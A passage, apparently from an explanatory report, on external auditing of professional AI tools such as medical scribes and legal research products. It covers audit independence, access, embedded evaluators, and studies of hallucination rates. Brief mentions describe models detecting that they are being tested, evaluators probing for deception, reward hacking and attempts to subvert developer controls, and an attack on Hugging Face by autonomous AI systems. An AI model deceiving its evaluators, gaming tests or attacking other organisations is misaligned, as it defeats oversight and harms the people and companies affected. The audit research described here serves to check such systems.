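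The main objection to such logs is privacy. An AI scribe's complete logs would include recordings of patients discussing their health, and a law firm's would include privileged conversations. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata, such as times and version numbers, to text. Their program stores fingerprints of each request and response, with an optional short preview. If the clinic still has note 8812, it can use the fingerprint to prove that the scribe produced that text. But it can't use the fingerprint to check whether the patient mentioned the drug, because nobody can recover a conversation from its fingerprint. Someone therefore has to keep the source to judge whether a statement is unsupported.

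OpenAI faces this trade-off with the system that monitors Astra for unauthorised actions. It has promised not to retain some customers' data, so it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. It also can't link the steps of a task together for some requests that have no lasting conversation identifier. A clinic could compromise by deleting most recordings after a few weeks, which would give patients and pharmacists time to report mistakes. It could keep a small random sample for longer, with the patients' consent and under tight access rules. Errors that surface later would be harder to investigate, but that seems acceptable.

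Staff also have privacy interests. The entry showing that a doctor signed a note 17 minutes after the draft, with no edits, helps an investigator see whether doctors are checking the drafts, but it also lets a manager rank doctors by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs as an excuse for surveillance, and want access to the logs to be logged too.

An audit trail shows the order of events, but not what caused them. The error in note 8812 came after both the scribe's connection to the new records system and the switch to version 4.2. To separate the two, a technician could run the same recording through version 4.2 repeatedly with a corrected medication list. If the drug disappears from the draft every time, the list probably caused the error. The technician can run this test only because the trail identifies the version, template and sources. It is still unclear whether trails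 help investigators in practice, since Ojewale and colleagues demonstrate their program on imagined cases and leave field trials to later research.

Documentation does not find errors by itself, and nothing in the trail for note 8812 flagged the drug before the pharmacist called. After her call, the clinic could search the documentation for every other note the scribe had drafted from the new system's medication lists since 29 May. Doctors could then check those notes first, including the ones nobody had complained about.

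## What makes an audit external

An external audit lets a clinic rely on someone other than the vendor to judge a tool, which helps only if that person could have found and reported something the vendor would dislike. An audit is external if it meets four conditions:

1. The auditor fixes the criteria before seeing any results.
2. The auditor is independent of both the developer and the vendor.
3. The auditor has enough access to support its conclusions.
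4. The auditor is free to publish those conclusions.

An auditor who chooses the criteria after seeing the errors can change the result substantially. Suppose an auditor finds errors in 9 of 300 notes, and in 5 of them the only error is an outdated drug. If the auditor then decides that outdated drugs don't count, the hallucination rate falls from 3% to 1.3%. Setting written criteria in advance may not be enough. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu et al., 2022), a review of audits in finance, food safety and other fields, cites a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made the inspectors more consistent.

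The same review contains good evidence that independence matters. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firms did. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Rotating auditors might prevent this, but the evidence is mixed, because each new auditor has to learn the business. None of these studies involved language models, but a consultant who measures a model's hallucination rate presumably also has an incentive to report a low one, in order to be hired for the next version.

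### Four borderline cases

| Auditor | Criteria fixed beforehand | Independent | Enough access | Free to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark firm that lets vendors withdraw | Usually | Partly, since it needs vendors to take part | For its own questions | Not the results of those that withdraw |
| A consultant paid by the vendor | Only if the contract protects them | No | Often very good | Usually needs consent |
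| A hospital testing a tool it has bought | Up to the hospital | Of the vendor, but not of its own purchase | Good for its own patients | Depends on the contract |
| An academic with an ordinary subscription | Up to the academic | Yes | Answers only | Yes, unless the terms of use forbid it |

The benchmark firm can mislead readers even if every number it publishes is correct. Suppose it tests five AI scribes with hallucination rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 8%, and the vendors of the two worst withdraw them before publication. The average in the report is then 2% instead of 4%. If the report named the vendors that withdrew, readers would at least know that some results were missing.

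People often call a consultant's work a third-party audit, but the vendor may control so much of it that the label is little evidence of independence. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of just one assessment and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may be no different in practice from an internal one when the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

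The hospital is doing a second-party audit, in which a customer checks a supplier. It has the recordings and the notes, so it may learn more about its own error rate than any outsider could. But the managers who chose the tool may prefer favorable results, and other hospitals gain nothing if the contract keeps the results private.

The academic is the most independent of the four but can test only what the vendor makes available, and a vendor can refuse access to a product and then dismiss the audit for not covering it. Lerner, a legal technology columnist at Law360 Pulse (which belongs to LexisNexis, one of the vendors concerned), gives an example from the 2024 Stanford study of legal research tools. The researchers said that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They tested a different Thomson Reuters product, and the company then objected that they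 had tested the wrong one.

Well-established audits often fail to meet all four conditions too. Raji and colleagues tabulated ten third-party schemes, in areas ranging from children's products to nursing homes. Only three require public disclosure of the audit's contents. In six, the audited party selects and pays the auditor, but all six require auditors to hold accreditation, which they can lose. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, may withdraw accreditation from an auditor that certified a supplier later linked to an outbreak of food poisoning. An AI auditor paid by a vendor has no comparable accreditation to lose.

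### What each level of access reveals

How much access is enough depends on what the auditor wants to claim:

| Access | What an auditor can conclude about hallucination | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often the tool errs on the auditor's own questions | The rate in use, and often the exact version |
| Test account with settings | Whether errors depend on the version, template or search settings | The rate in use |
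| Logs of real use | The rate in use, if the source material survives | Often, why the errors happen |
| Retrieval sources | Whether the search failed or the model misread a good document | How common each failure is in use |
| The model itself | Whether internal signals or targeted attacks expose further errors | What customers ask, and what the rest of the product does |

These kinds of access cannot be ranked from least to most, because an auditor can have the model's weights but no logs. Without logs, an auditor cannot estimate the model's error rate in use, however many test questions it asks, because that rate depends on the mix of questions users ask.

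Suppose an auditor tests a legal research tool with 500 simple look-ups and 500 questions that compare the law of several states. The tool gets 2% of the look-ups and 20% of the comparisons wrong, so its error rate in the audit is 11%. If 95% of lawyers' real questions are look-ups, the error rate in use is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. If 70% are comparisons, it is 14.6%. Asking 50,000 questions instead of 1,000 would give more precise estimates of the error rate for each type, but it would not show how often lawyers ask each type. Without that information, the auditor can say only that the error rate in use is between 2% and 20%, and even that assumes that real questions of each type are about as hard as the auditor's.

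A vendor could narrow the range by publishing the share of each type of question instead of handing over clients' questions, though the auditor would have to trust those shares. If the vendor provides logs, the auditor should draw the sample. Raji and colleagues describe a study that found PricewaterhouseCoopers' monitoring audits had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. An AI scribe's logs also need to include the recordings.

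Seeing which sources a tool retrieved helps an auditor explain its errors. If a legal tool states a rule that a court has overturned, the auditor can check whether the tool retrieved the later decision. If it didn't, the vendor should examine the search step or the database. Otherwise, the model ignored or misread the decision.

In Vadlamani and colleagues' list of auditors, those furthest from the developer usually have the least access. Internal teams have full access, trusted third parties have partial access, and outside researchers and users see only inputs and outputs. Regulators are the exception, as they can be independent and still have a great deal of access.

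### What researchers think auditors need

Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the weakest point of AI auditing, but most of their proposals concern the institutions around an audit. They want an oversight board to set rules on independence, and they see advantages in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor. They also propose a national incident reporting system, so auditors know where to look, and a register of audit results. They would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics, whose interest in novel questions may not match what the public needs checked. They admit that their evidence is selective and that the features they recommend may work only in combination. For instance, access may achieve little if the auditor isn't independent.

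Where Raji and colleagues concentrate on who audits, *Auditing large language models* (2023), by Mökander and co-authors, concentrates on what they audit. It divides the work into three layers:

- A governance audit examines the developer's processes. For an AI scribe, it might ask whether anyone has to test a new version before release.
- A model audit tests the language model before developers build products on it.
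- An application audit tests the finished product, for example by comparing the scribe's notes with recordings.

A clinic gets its AI scribe's hallucination rate from the application audit, because that audit tests the whole product. But it describes only the version tested, and a governance audit can show whether the next version is likely to get the same scrutiny. Mökander and co-authors argue that the layers of auditing provide effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. Coordination is difficult for professional tools because one company may build the model and another the scribe, and each may refuse access to the other's auditor.

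*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than submit questions and read answers. With access to a model's internals, they can mount stronger attacks, study how it produces its outputs and retrain it to bring out hidden behaviour. The paper also calls for auditors to be given information about training and deployment, including documentation, data and the developer's own test results.

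*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the more limited kind of access. Question-and-answer testing provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any model and carries fewer risks than giving access to its internals. The two papers conflict less than their emphasis suggests, since this one treats such access as the minimum and accepts that some audits need more. But it overstates the case by calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. A vendor that recognises an auditor's account could give it a better version of the tool, and models have sometimes detected that they were being tested.

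An auditor counting hallucinations seems to need a fair sample of logs and the source documents far more than the model's weights. Casper and colleagues' case for inside access is strongest where a model might hide dangerous behaviour that ordinary questions rarely trigger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing the finished model could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. A fabricated citation, by contrast, appears in the output, where anyone with the right law report can detect it.

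### Audits that lend credit without scrutiny

A weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades buyers to stop checking. Even a sound method can mislead buyers if they assume it covered more than it did. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised its software as 100% accurate across demographic groups according to a method developed by the American Civil Liberties Union. As Raji and colleagues point out, the claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected images of people's faces. A scribe vendor could likewise advertise an audit of its data security next to a claim about accuracy, and a hurried buyer might think the auditor had checked both.

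One recent criticism concerns METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the idea of placing METR's staff inside the company to bank supervision. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties.

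*Clarifying METR's auditing role* had explained earlier that METR did not mean to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Gyges's objection is therefore strongest against those who present METR's work as supervision. An evaluator without power over a company can still find and publish errors, which is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for enforcement.

### Standards for auditors

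Standards for AI auditors are recent and mostly address how auditors work, not how they should count errors. In 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems. Such certification is close to a governance audit. It shows that a vendor manages AI in an orderly way, but not that the vendor's notes are accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grading audits by the assurance they offer, from time-limited checks to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception.

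The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators operate. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to use the standard to document the conditions of the pilot. This would let readers see how independent an evaluation was without having to decide whether to call it an "audit".

None of these settles whether an outdated drug counts as a hallucination. Vadlamani and colleagues want each field to write its own measurable specifications, as finance and environmental law have done. Medicine and law would need to do the same before hallucination rates from two auditors could be compared. Too much detail has drawbacks, however. Raji and colleagues cite research suggesting that very strict accounting standards can encourage box-ticking and weaken auditors' judgement in unusual cases. They favour accreditation by a professional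 body over state licensing, partly because licensing tends to reduce the number of practitioners and the evidence that it improves their work is mixed.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announces "employee-like access" for a METR team and explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. It wants evaluators to examine the confidential material and report reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

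OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for its first phase of embedded assessments, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) report the terms at Anthropic.

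| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
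| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

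The right to describe what they could not see may be the most useful term for other auditors to copy. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an audit of an AI scribe stated that the vendor refused access to interpreted visits, a clinic with many such visits would know not to rely on the overall rate.

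Payment and purpose also vary. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee and covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so to Mowshowitz its role looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to external audit.

The subjects announced for these programmes do not include factual accuracy. OpenAI's assessors will study alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and one of them, Apollo Research, will look for attempts by models to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce will examine tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. Anthropic describes METR's task as risk assessment. These subjects overlap somewhat with factual accuracy, since a model that deceives people may state falsehoods,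 but a lawyer should not take a favourable report from any of these evaluators as evidence that the model invents fewer cases.

### Cost, secrecy, obsolescence and tuning

External audits are expensive. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers behind the Stanford study, told Lerner that they take enormous resources and that academics shouldn't have to do them to substantiate vendors' claims. He suggested that law firms use their buying power to demand public benchmarks. Sharing an audit reduces the work for each participant. If two experts each check 1,000 notes at five minutes per note, the audit takes about 167 hours in total, which is too much for any small practice but comes to 20 minutes per clinic when divided among 500 clinics. Each clinic would still have to adjust the results for its own mix of patients.

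Audits could be a heavier burden for young companies, especially if the scope is vague, such as "ethics". Raji and colleagues suggest choosing targets by risk or by complaints when there isn't enough money to audit everyone. Complaints don't reliably show where problems are, since some communities complain less than others about the same problem.

Vendors also object that auditors would see trade secrets. Raji and colleagues reply that every audit system they examined gives auditors some privileged access, and that vendors can grant access without disclosing everything. NIST, for instance, tests facial recognition programs through a purpose-built interface, so companies don't have to hand over their models. A scribe auditor could similarly run its recordings through the vendor's system and publish only the totals. Patients' privacy is harder to protect than the vendor's secrets, because checking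 notes from real use requires someone to hear the consultations. The auditor could do that inside the hospital's own systems and take away only the labels.

A third objection is that the vendor may have replaced the audited version by the time the report appears, for example if an audit takes three months and the vendor updates its model every six weeks. Auditors can respond by repeating a smaller test after each major release and by examining the vendor's release process, which usually changes more slowly than the model. Repeated audits can also reveal broken promises, as when they showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

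Finally, vendors may tune a tool to the auditor's questions. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars emitted less in tests than on the road. Even without fraud, people prepare for inspections. A study of 205 English hospitals, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that patients rated the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. In nursing homes, unannounced visits gave better information about care, although announced ones could be better for finding organisational problems.

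An auditor can publish its criteria in advance but keep the questions secret and replace some of them each time. It can also compare error rates on old questions and new ones of similar difficulty. If a legal tool gets 1% of 500 old questions wrong but 6% of 500 new ones, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the vendor has probably tuned the tool to the old set. Running some of the questions through ordinary customer accounts would help show whether the vendor gives its auditor a better product than it sells.

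## What external audits of professional AI tools have found

Outsiders have tested AI tools for legal research, medical notes and news, and in all three fields found more errors than the vendors' statements had suggested. A Stanford-led study of legal research tools comes closest to meeting the four conditions for an external audit. Even that study could not measure how often the tools make errors in ordinary use.

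### The Stanford study of legal research tools

In spring 2024, researchers from Stanford and Yale put 202 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the owner of Westlaw), the two companies that have long dominated legal research in the United States. *Hallucination-Free?* reports that they registered the questions publicly before the test so that they could not pick them based on how the tools performed. They had tried one question beforehand and reworded a few during the test, but the reworded questions did not substantially change the results. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 on law that varies by place or changes over time, 30 on simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a false premise.

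The researchers had roughly the access of an ordinary user. They pasted each question into the product by hand, and people with legal expertise graded every answer:

1. They checked whether the answer was correct. A single false statement made it incorrect, and an answer that declined or missed the point counted as a refusal.
2. If it was correct, they checked whether it was misgrounded (the wrong source for a key claim) or ungrounded (no source).
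3. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete. Only correct answers with sound citations were accurate.

Suppose a user asks a tool whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The answer "yes" counts as accurate if it cites Obergefell v. Hodges and incomplete if it cites nothing. If it cites Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning, it counts as a hallucination even though "yes" is right. To test the grading, a reviewer who had seen only the written criteria regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.77, which is high for labels of this kind.

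| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

With 202 questions, Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way and Westlaw's 33% has one of about 6, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate looks as low as Lexis+ AI's only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. If incomplete answers are excluded, about 45% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI.

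Westlaw's longer answers gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI kept its error rate per word but wrote 350 words per answer instead of 219, about 26% of its answers would contain an error. Length could therefore explain roughly half the gap between the two products.

Some of the errors were elementary. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which a state court cannot do on a question of federal law. It also attributed a defendant's position to the court. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as valid, citing the case in which the state's highest court had struck it down.

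Because the tools list the documents they retrieve, the researchers could also look for likely causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Lexis+ AI apparently had more to gain from better search, and Westlaw from better reasoning about the documents it retrieved.

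The researchers also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes discussed an overruled case without citing it. They never saw the tool cite a case that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. Suppressing such citations, though it may seem sensible, removes the link a lawyer would need to check the claims most likely to be wrong.

### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, then objected that the first version of the study, released in May 2024, had tested the wrong product, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on the company's practical guides. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker made the same criticism, according to the legal technology news site LawNext. He asked Westlaw's tool why Justice Ginsburg dissented in Obergefell, a question Ask Practical Law AI had answered incorrectly, and it correctly replied that she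 had not dissented.

Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers tested the Westlaw tool on their questions between 23 and 27 May. It answered more than twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often. The objection about the product was fair, but the new test did not help Thomson Reuters. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) led with the comparison to LexisNexis.

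Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, then suggested in a company post that the Stanford set included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He wrote that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Those tests used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements.

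A different mix of questions could explain some of the gap. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and did not present their results as rates for ordinary use, since only the vendors know what customers ask. But if Westlaw's tool gets 42% of such questions right, its overall accuracy can reach 90% only if they make up less than about 17% of use, even if it answers every other question correctly. The researchers also found hallucination rates only slightly lower on general research questions than on those about particular places or times. Thomson Reuters' post did not include the questions or grading rules behind its 90% figure, so outsiders could not check it.

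Some of the disagreement was over the word "hallucination". Dahn had said in a podcast that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", then explained that made-up case names and statutes had become uncommon. That could be true of a tool that hallucinates in a third of its answers under the Stanford definition. LexisNexis' promise of hallucination-free linked citations was just as narrow. The researchers point out that a tool could meet it by citing Brown v. Board of Education in every answer, regardless of the question.

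LexisNexis told LawNext that its own analysis had found a much lower rate of hallucination and that the researchers had not contacted it. It also said that an upgrade released in late April, after the tests, addressed many of the problems. Even so, it advertised the first version of the study. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis highlighted that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as its rival's product, although the researchers had not yet tested the rival's main research tool.

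In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (August 2024), Dahn argued that a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer does little harm, because a lawyer who reads the cited case will notice it. The Stanford researchers disagree, because such errors are hard to spot. Both agree that lawyers must check every answer, and Dahn adds that this would remain true even if only 1% contained errors. Whether lawyers actually do so matters because customers had by then asked Westlaw's tool over 1.5 million questions, and even at 90% accuracy about 150,000 answers would have been inaccurate.

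Some lawyers check the output of AI tools, like the public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* who read the cases a tool had cited, but others don't. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes court filings reviewed that October whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). These cases show that unchecked errors still reach courts, but they don't measure how often the products make them.

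### Vals AI and the missing market leaders

Thomson Reuters had also called for independent benchmarks. On 16 October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published one that compared legal research tools with lawyers. *VLAIR* covers ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with model answers. Vals AI discarded one question because it contained an error.

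Vals AI had much better technical access than the Stanford researchers. In July 2025 it submitted each question at least three times, mostly through programming interfaces (APIs). After it removed details that would identify the product, at least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer for accuracy (50%), quality of sources (40%) and suitability to send to a client or colleague (10%). Practising lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI.

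LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports accuracy of 81% for Counsel Stack, 80% for Alexi and ChatGPT, 79% for Midpage and 71% for the lawyers. The specialised products averaged 76% for source quality, compared with 70% for ChatGPT. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, while the products took seconds or minutes.

Vals AI suspects that the lawyers lost marks because their short answers left out parts of the reference answers, so their lower score does not necessarily mean that they made more false statements. They also received fewer scores of zero than the AI products. ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a judgment or law, answered from memory anyway and earned partial credit. The scoring may therefore have partly rewarded guessing.

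Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep working on each question and apparently no supervising partner to send back weak answers. Vals AI states that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they won. Those figures would give AI an overall lead of about 21 points, but the AI products finished only 5 to 9 points ahead. Vals AI may have calculated these figures differently.

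The biggest gap in the results is the absence of LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and vLex, the three largest providers of AI legal research. The first two did not opt in and gave LawNext no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI's terms allow any vendor to withdraw at that stage. LexisNexis had also withdrawn from Vals AI's first legal report, published that February and covering other tasks, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

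Some vendors complained that scores are out of date by the time they appear. This is a reasonable complaint, but the delay affected every participant. Artificial Lawyer suggests another motive, which is that a market leader has more to lose from a comparison, even if it falls short by only a percentage point. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind grading offers some protection against favouritism but does not help with results that vendors withheld.

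### Why the legal results do not form a trend

It would be easy to conclude that legal AI improved from 42% or 65% accuracy in 2024 to about 80% in 2025. But the two studies tested none of the same legal products, and almost everything else about them differed too:

| | Stanford, 2024 | Vals AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Deliberately challenging | Typical of private practice |
| Help with the search | None | Often the jurisdiction to search |
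| Accuracy | Share of answers with no false statement and sound citations | Average score against a model answer |
| Right answer, wrong citation | Hallucination | Loses marks for sources |

Telling the tools where to search may have made a considerable difference, since law from the wrong place, court or period contributed to between 23% and 38% of each product's hallucinations in the Stanford study. Because answers could earn partial credit, an 80% accuracy score does not imply a 20% hallucination rate. It could mean that every answer was slightly incomplete, or that four in five were perfect and the rest earned no credit.

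Vals AI's participants did worst on questions that required combining the laws of several states. They scored 14 points lower on average on these 14 questions, and all of them struggled with the only one that covered all 50 states. The companies that did not take part advertise their tools for this task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's promise to "save hours or even days" by searching every state at once, and notes that the vendors provide few technical details. Vals AI points out that a purpose-built survey tool should do better than the general prompts it used, so its result is weak evidence about Westlaw's product.

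Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the Vals AI study, told Artificial Lawyer that it did not test research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the biggest problems. A tool that scores well on everyday questions may therefore not do as well on court filings, where errors can lead to sanctions.

Legal tests from 2026 do not settle whether the market leaders, Westlaw and Lexis, have improved. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), updated in October, contains 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law, and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 75.44%. The benchmark tests AI models, not the research products that law firms buy. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This comparison comes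 closer to showing a trend because the models faced the same task, but it also leaves out Westlaw and Lexis.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that legal evaluations appear slowly while the field changes quickly, and that they measure different tasks. Since the Stanford test, both market leaders have released new tools, LexisNexis's Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel that August, according to LLRX. The Stanford percentages therefore describe older products, and lawyers choosing between the current ones have no comparable figures. Repeating the Stanford test could provide them. The Stanford researchers published half of their questions and answers and withheld the rest so that vendors could not tune their products to the whole set.

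### Ontario's approved AI scribes

In May 2026 Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, reported in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* on how the Canadian province had chosen AI scribes for its doctors. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had tested the products while deciding which vendors to approve. For the external audit, the auditor general examined the agency's records and how it had used the test results, but did not test the products herself.

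Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each vendor ran them through its own scribe and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two other provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. All 20 products that Supply Ontario went on to approve had made at least one type of error:

| Error | Approved products |
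|---|---|
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one of the two notes | 17 of 20 |
| Missed some or all of those details in both notes | 6 of 20 |

The invented material included referrals for therapy and blood tests, as well as a statement that the doctor had found no masses. None of this was in the recordings. A later doctor could take the statement as evidence that someone had examined the patient and ruled out a lump.

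The auditor uses the word "hallucination" only for invented material, so news reports might easily say that 9 products hallucinated. But a wrong drug name is also a statement that the recording does not support. If it counts as a hallucination, between 12 and all 20 of the products hallucinated, depending on how many made both errors. Omissions of mental health details affected more products than either kind of false statement.

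These figures count products rather than notes, and two recordings are far too few to estimate any product's error rate. A scribe that invents something in one note out of five has a 64% chance of producing two notes without invented material, so the 11 products that invented nothing may be no better than some of the other nine. The recordings may also have been harder or easier than an average visit. The auditor did not report a comparison with notes that doctors had written from the same recordings, so readers cannot tell from the results whether the scribes did worse than doctors.

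Vendors produced the notes unsupervised, so they could also have made their results look better than they were by generating several notes and submitting the best one. A scribe that invents something in half its notes has an 88% chance of producing at least one clean note in three attempts. Each vendor signed a statement that its notes were unedited. The auditor warned of this risk but did not report that any vendor had exploited it.

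Accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points in the vendor scoring, or about 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum in any category. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and every security criterion could still have qualified, because 407 points remained available.

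Supply Ontario also accepted many of the vendors' assurances. To reach the scored stage, vendors only had to declare that they met requirements such as producing comprehensive notes. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no outside security audit or certificate. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe their controls against bias but not to show test results, even though a scribe may misunderstand patients with certain accents. Its two recordings were very unlikely to reveal such a problem.

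Supply Ontario refused to increase the weight given to accuracy, security and bias, arguing that mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave these enough weight. However, it agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems, require evidence of bias testing and consider live demonstrations. It also said it would explore with vendors whether future AI scribes could require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed each note. For existing contracts, it now requires an annual outside report on security.

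Minimum scores would fix the worst feature of the old system, because extra points for being local could no longer make up for failing on accuracy. But a threshold based on two recordings would still let through many unreliable products and might reject some good ones.

The products may have improved since the tests. The purchasing arrangement took effect in April 2025, so the results were probably more than a year old when the auditor published them. Supply Ontario had awarded points for continuous monitoring and improvement of accuracy, but it has not committed in its published replies to retesting the 20 products, so doctors cannot tell which vendors have fixed their errors. The annual reports will not show this, because they cover security and not whether the scribe records the right drug. The auditor's office plans a follow-up report after two years. Having vendors run the original recordings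 through their current versions would be a cheap start, provided that someone watched them do it and added recordings they had not seen.

### AI assistants and the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, reports a much larger test, of general-purpose assistants. In May and June that year, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They used the free versions, so they didn't need the vendors' permission. They judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

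The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 31% had a serious problem with sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had a major problem with accuracy, including invented details and outdated facts. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.
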